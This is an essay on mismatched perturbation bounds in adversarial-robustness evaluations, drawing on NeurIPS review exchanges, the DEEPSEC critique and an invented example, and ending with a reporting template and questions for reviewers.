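*Adversarial training for free!* (2019) proposed reducing the compute needed for adversarial training by computing the perturbations in the same backward pass as the weight updates. In its NeurIPS reviews, the first reviewer objected to the size of the attack bound, not to a difference between the training and attack bounds. The reviewer wrote that the epsilon of 2/255 used in the ImageNet attacks was "too small a value to reflect the robustness of the model".

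The researchers answered in one sentence that results for other perturbation sizes, up to 7/255, were already in a figure and the appendix. They also ran stronger attacks on an ImageNet model, which kept 40.0% accuracy under PGD with ten restarts and 38.6% under a Carlini-Wagner attack, but they didn't repeat the epsilon for these results in their response.

The reviewer raised the rating from 5 to 7 but still wanted some attacks at a larger epsilon. In the NeurIPS meta-review, the area chair called the response "generally satisfying". In its own response to reviewers that year, a group with a rival fast training method called the whole epsilon range from 1 to 7 too small.

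Pointing to results at more perturbation sizes answers the complaint that a paper tested only one, but it doesn't settle which size matters. The one-sentence answer also omits whether the larger sizes were used in training. Attacking one model at seven sizes produces a robustness curve with a mismatch at every size except the one used in training. Training a separate model for each size produces seven matched results, but doesn't show how any single model performs outside its training bound.

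### A comparison with a public model at 0.3

In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) argued that adversarial training becomes harder to optimise as the perturbation bound grows, and proposed varying epsilon during training. The paper's first NeurIPS reviewer asked for stronger attacks, L2 results and a comparison with the models from two public challenges, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. Sharma and Chen had attacked the MNIST model outside the perturbation bound it was trained for.

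This comparison could easily have been mismatched, because the main MNIST results in the response used an L-infinity bound of 0.4 and the challenge model was trained for 0.3. Liu and colleagues avoided this by comparing the two models at 0.3, using the same architecture as the challenge.

| Model | Accuracy under 100-step PGD | With 50 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 95.08% | 93.01% |
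| Challenge model | 92.52% | 89.62% |

They chose the right attack bound, because nobody had claimed that the challenge model would withstand 0.4. But they don't say in the response whether they trained their own model for 0.3 or 0.4. If it was 0.4, the larger training bound, rather than the new schedule, could explain some of the lead.

The choice of attack is a bigger worry, because the comparison at 0.3 used only PGD. At 0.4, the same response lists error rates of 10.86% under PGD and 19.58% under Square Attack for a model trained with constant epsilon, a gap that suggests gradient masking. The new schedules still had lower error rates under Square Attack at 0.4, about 17%, so the method may well have helped, but the size of its lead over the challenge model is much less certain.

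Liu and colleagues answered the L2 request by training MNIST models with an L2 bound of 4. At a high learning rate, training with a constant epsilon failed to converge, but the new schedules worked. This shows that the method carries over to another norm, but not how well a model trained for L-infinity resists an L2 attack, which the reviewer may have wanted to know. Liu and colleagues gave no comparison for the CIFAR-10 challenge.

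The first reviewer raised the score to accept and credited the stronger attacks. Another reviewer had asked for a larger dataset such as ImageNet. Liu and colleagues replied that they knew of no work reporting adversarial training results on ImageNet. The reviewer found several such papers after a quick search and doubted that the response had dealt with the criticism. *Adversarial training for free!* had reported ImageNet results at NeurIPS a year earlier. The area chair wrote in the meta-review that the response had answered some of the reviewers' many questions.

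### What each kind of answer settles

| Answer | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Results at added bounds | How the same models do at other sizes or norms | How a model trained for those bounds would do |
| A matched baseline | Whether the result survives against a model trained for the attack bound | Whether the baseline is a good one |
| A narrower claim | Whether the wording fits the evidence | The broader question |
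| "Retraining costs too much" | Why the experiment is missing | Everything the experiment would have tested |

When a paper compares attacks, testing at more bounds can show whether the ranking holds and how much the lead changes. In 2020, a reviewer asked a group with a new transfer attack to test it at three perturbation sizes on ImageNet. Its average success rate was 84.77% at 16/255, 50.56% at 8/255 and 20.89% at 4/255, while the next-best attack scored 72.34%, 42.05% and 17.60%. The lead shrank from 12.4 percentage points to 3.3, but in relative terms the new attack succeeded 17% to 20% more often at every size. These results are good evidence for the ranking, but because the lead in points varies so much, it should be quoted with its epsilon.

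The same group also tested an adversarially trained ResNet released by someone else. At an epsilon of 0.1, the network's error rate was 48.60% under the new attack and 42.30% under the attack it was compared with. At 0.03, the rates were 37.10% and 36.60%. The response identifies the checkpoint only by a web link and gives neither its training bound nor its error rate without an attack. Readers therefore can't tell which epsilon, if either, exceeded the training bound, or how many of the errors the attacks caused.

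Another 2020 exchange involved a clearer mismatch. A reviewer asked for an L1 attack on a defence trained on L-infinity perturbations of the pixels and on perturbed inputs to an image generator. Under L1, the defence kept 30.70% accuracy, compared with 21.37% for an ordinary L-infinity model. The researchers correctly called the L1 attacks "unseen". The comparison is fair in that neither model had trained on L1, although the new defence was also almost five points more accurate on clean images. Without an L1-trained model for comparison or the size of the L1 attack, readers cannot judge whether 30.70% is good.

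The NeurIPS meta-review of *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) records only one criticism, which is that reviewers wanted a comparison with the best standard adversarial training of the time. The area chair found this "well-addressed" in the response, which included the new comparison. A promise to add it later wouldn't have given reviewers the evidence they had asked for.

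A reviewer also raised L2 perturbations in those reviews, and the researchers clarified that they considered only L-infinity. This answer is complete if the abstract and conclusion state the same limit. The researchers added that their methods could easily be extended to L2, but that is a prediction until somebody runs the experiment.

### When retraining costs too much

One group in these records agreed that training with several perturbation bounds would make its comparison with adversarial training fairer. It had used an L2 bound of 0.25 because that was a common setting. It promised a sweep for the final version but said that one of its experiments needed too much computation to finish before the response deadline. The explanation is honest, but the reviewers still had to judge the paper without knowing whether a better-chosen bound would have made the baseline stronger.

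A paper that ranks a new defence above older ones at an L1 bound of 12 needs a strong model trained for that bound to support the ranking, even if the researchers have little compute. But retraining a large network can take more compute than the rest of the project, and requiring it for every mismatched experiment would leave the subject to a few rich groups. It would also exclude useful results, since an attack on a released checkpoint can show a practical weakness in that checkpoint without retraining.

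Cost is therefore a good reason to leave out an experiment, but not to keep a claim that depends on it. Authors who plead cost should give a figure, such as the hours for one run and the hardware, because estimates go out of date. By 2020, single-step training could bring a CIFAR-10 model to 45% accuracy at 8/255 in six minutes, compared with 80 hours reported earlier for PGD training. (Single-step training sometimes fails suddenly, leaving a model with no resistance to PGD, so a baseline made this way needs careful testing.)

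Authors should also say whether they looked for a matched checkpoint or tried fine-tuning. If neither worked, they can train a small network for each bound. This gives a rough idea of how much the mismatch matters but can't replace a large baseline.

Reviewers, in turn, should identify which claim needs the compute-intensive experiment. If the authors withdraw that claim, the objection is resolved, although the reviewers may then find the remaining result too small for the conference.

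### When the criticism comes after publication

DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. In a poster at the same conference, *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini objected that DEEPSEC's evaluation violated the threat model of every defence that had stated one. For example, it used L0 and L1 attacks to test a PGD-trained model, although that defence was designed only for L-infinity changes of up to 0.031 on CIFAR-10. Some of the L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 used changes of 0.1 or 0.2, roughly three and six times that limit.

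Carlini wrote that when evaluators use a different threat model from the original one, this "should be stated explicitly". He didn't ask for a ban on such tests, but he objected to averaging over threat models. DEEPSEC's average gave L-infinity attacks a weight of 50%, L2 attacks 45% and L0 attacks 5%, a mixture that no real attacker would use.

DEEPSEC had several faults besides the mismatch, so the mismatch's effect on its results can't be isolated. The DEEPSEC team generated adversarial examples on undefended models and replayed them against the defences. Its PGD-trained model was also a poor copy of the original, because the team had mixed clean images into the training, used too small a network and stopped after 20 epochs instead of 83. That model performed worse than one trained with a weaker form of adversarial training. Anyone who retrains a rival defence as a matched baseline can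 make the same mistakes, so they should first check that their code reproduces the defence's published accuracy at its original bound.

A group that attacked 13 defences in 2020 handled this better. When a reviewer asked about threat models, the group replied that the defences used different norms and perturbation sizes, and that each attack had stayed within the bound used in the defence's original evaluation. Before submitting the paper, the group had also contacted the defences' designers and offered them code or adversarial examples to check.

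Access to code also settled the dispute over the attack that exceeded 8/255. Fort found the error in the attackers' private repository, the first author confirmed it by email, and the senior author acknowledged it publicly two days later. The disagreement over how strong the defence was proved harder to resolve, partly because Fort had tested a version built on all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, while the attackers, by his account, had used a demonstration version from a public notebook.

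Such problems have continued. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, write that many robustness assessments rely on mismatched models, unverified implementations and uneven computational budgets. "Mismatched models" may cover more than differences in the bound, but authors can prevent all three problems, or at least make them visible, by reporting their full set-up.

### A reporting template

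Some reviewers' objections come from unclear reporting. In 2020, one reviewer asked why a group had trained its models at 16/255, and the group replied that it had trained all of them at 8/255. Another reviewer exchange that year concerned whether an epsilon matched the one in the public CIFAR-10 challenge. The answer depended on whether the pixel scale from 0 to 255 counts zero, which is presumably the difference between 8/255 and 8/256. A short table in each paper would have prevented both exchanges.

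RobustBench's labels are not enough to identify the perturbation bound a model was trained for. Users load a checkpoint by giving a model name, a dataset and a threat model such as "Linf", which specifies the norm but not the size of the bound. They can also install either a fixed release or the latest version of the code, so the version belongs in the table too.

The following example is invented, including the checkpoint and the results. A group develops a new L2 attack and tests it on a released CIFAR-10 model.

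| Item | Entry for the invented experiment |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint and version | Example2025_WRN-28-10, library release 1.0, file checksum in the appendix |
| Training bound | L-infinity 8/255, confirmed in the training configuration |
| Attack bound | L2 0.5; neither bound contains the other |
| Pixel scale | 0 to 1, images of 32 by 32, normalisation inside the model |
| Attack settings | 200 steps, 5 random starts, any wrong class counts, first 1,000 test images |
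| Largest measured change | L2 0.500 |
| Seen or unseen | Unseen norm |
| Clean accuracy | 90.2% |
| Accuracy at the training bound | 60.4% under AutoAttack (published: 60.0%) |
| Accuracy at the attack bound | 61.8% under AutoAttack, 58.1% under the new attack |
| Undefended model at the attack bound | 0.0% under both |
| Model trained for the attack bound | 70.3% under AutoAttack, 69.9% under the new attack |

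If there is no matched baseline, the last row should give the reason. For a language model, the suffix length or embedding radius replaces epsilon, and the attack settings should include the chat template, number of attempts and judge.

An author in a hurry might summarise these results in one sentence:

> Our attack breaks state-of-the-art robust models and is 3.7 points stronger than AutoAttack.

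The results support something more modest:

> At L2 0.5, our attack lowers the accuracy of one checkpoint trained for L-infinity 8/255 to 58.1%, compared with 61.8% under AutoAttack. On a model trained for L2 0.5, the two attacks differ by 0.4 points.

The stated-bound rule requires removing "breaks", and results on one checkpoint can't support a claim about robust models in general. The last row of the table also changes how to interpret the 3.7 points. On the matched model, the new attack succeeds on only four more images in a thousand than AutoAttack, so most of its advantage may come from AutoAttack's weakness when L-infinity models are tested under L2. The attack could still be useful to people who test such models.

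### Questions for a reviewer

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, asks reviewers to word important questions carefully and to include them only when the response is likely to matter. For a suspected mismatch, the order of the questions also matters, because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary.

1. What does the paper claim? If it claims only that a named checkpoint loses accuracy at a stated bound, it doesn't need a matched baseline, and a reviewer shouldn't lower the score for the lack of one. Claims about a broken defence, a stronger attack or robust models in general need more.

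2. What was the checkpoint's training bound, and where did the authors find it? If it turns out to be the same as the attack bound, the reviewer should withdraw the objection. If the authors don't know, the paper isn't ready, although the answer may take them only an hour to find.

3. Did they reproduce the published accuracy at the training bound? An unexplained difference of several points on the full test set puts every later figure in doubt, and the reviewer shouldn't recommend acceptance until they have explained it.

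4. Did the finished inputs stay within the attack bound, and was the attack strong enough there? Perturbations that exceed the bound invalidate the result. If more steps, more restarts or a gradient-free attack lower a defence's accuracy substantially, the authors have to replace the reported figure, and the verdict should depend on the new one.

5. Could any model do well at this bound? If not, a low accuracy is no evidence against the defence, and a high one should worry the reviewer more, as it should have with the MNIST defence that Carlini broke in 2024.

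6. How do an undefended model and a model trained for the attack bound do under the same attack? If the matched model beats a new defence, the claim that the new defence is better at that bound has failed, and the verdict should change unless the paper has another contribution. If a new attack gains nothing on the matched model, the authors can keep the result for mismatched checkpoints and drop the general claim.

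7. If there is no matched baseline, have the authors narrowed the claim? Where they have done so in the title, abstract and conclusion as well as in the response, a reviewer can accept the paper on what remains. If they plead cost and keep the original claim, the objection stands and the score shouldn't rise.
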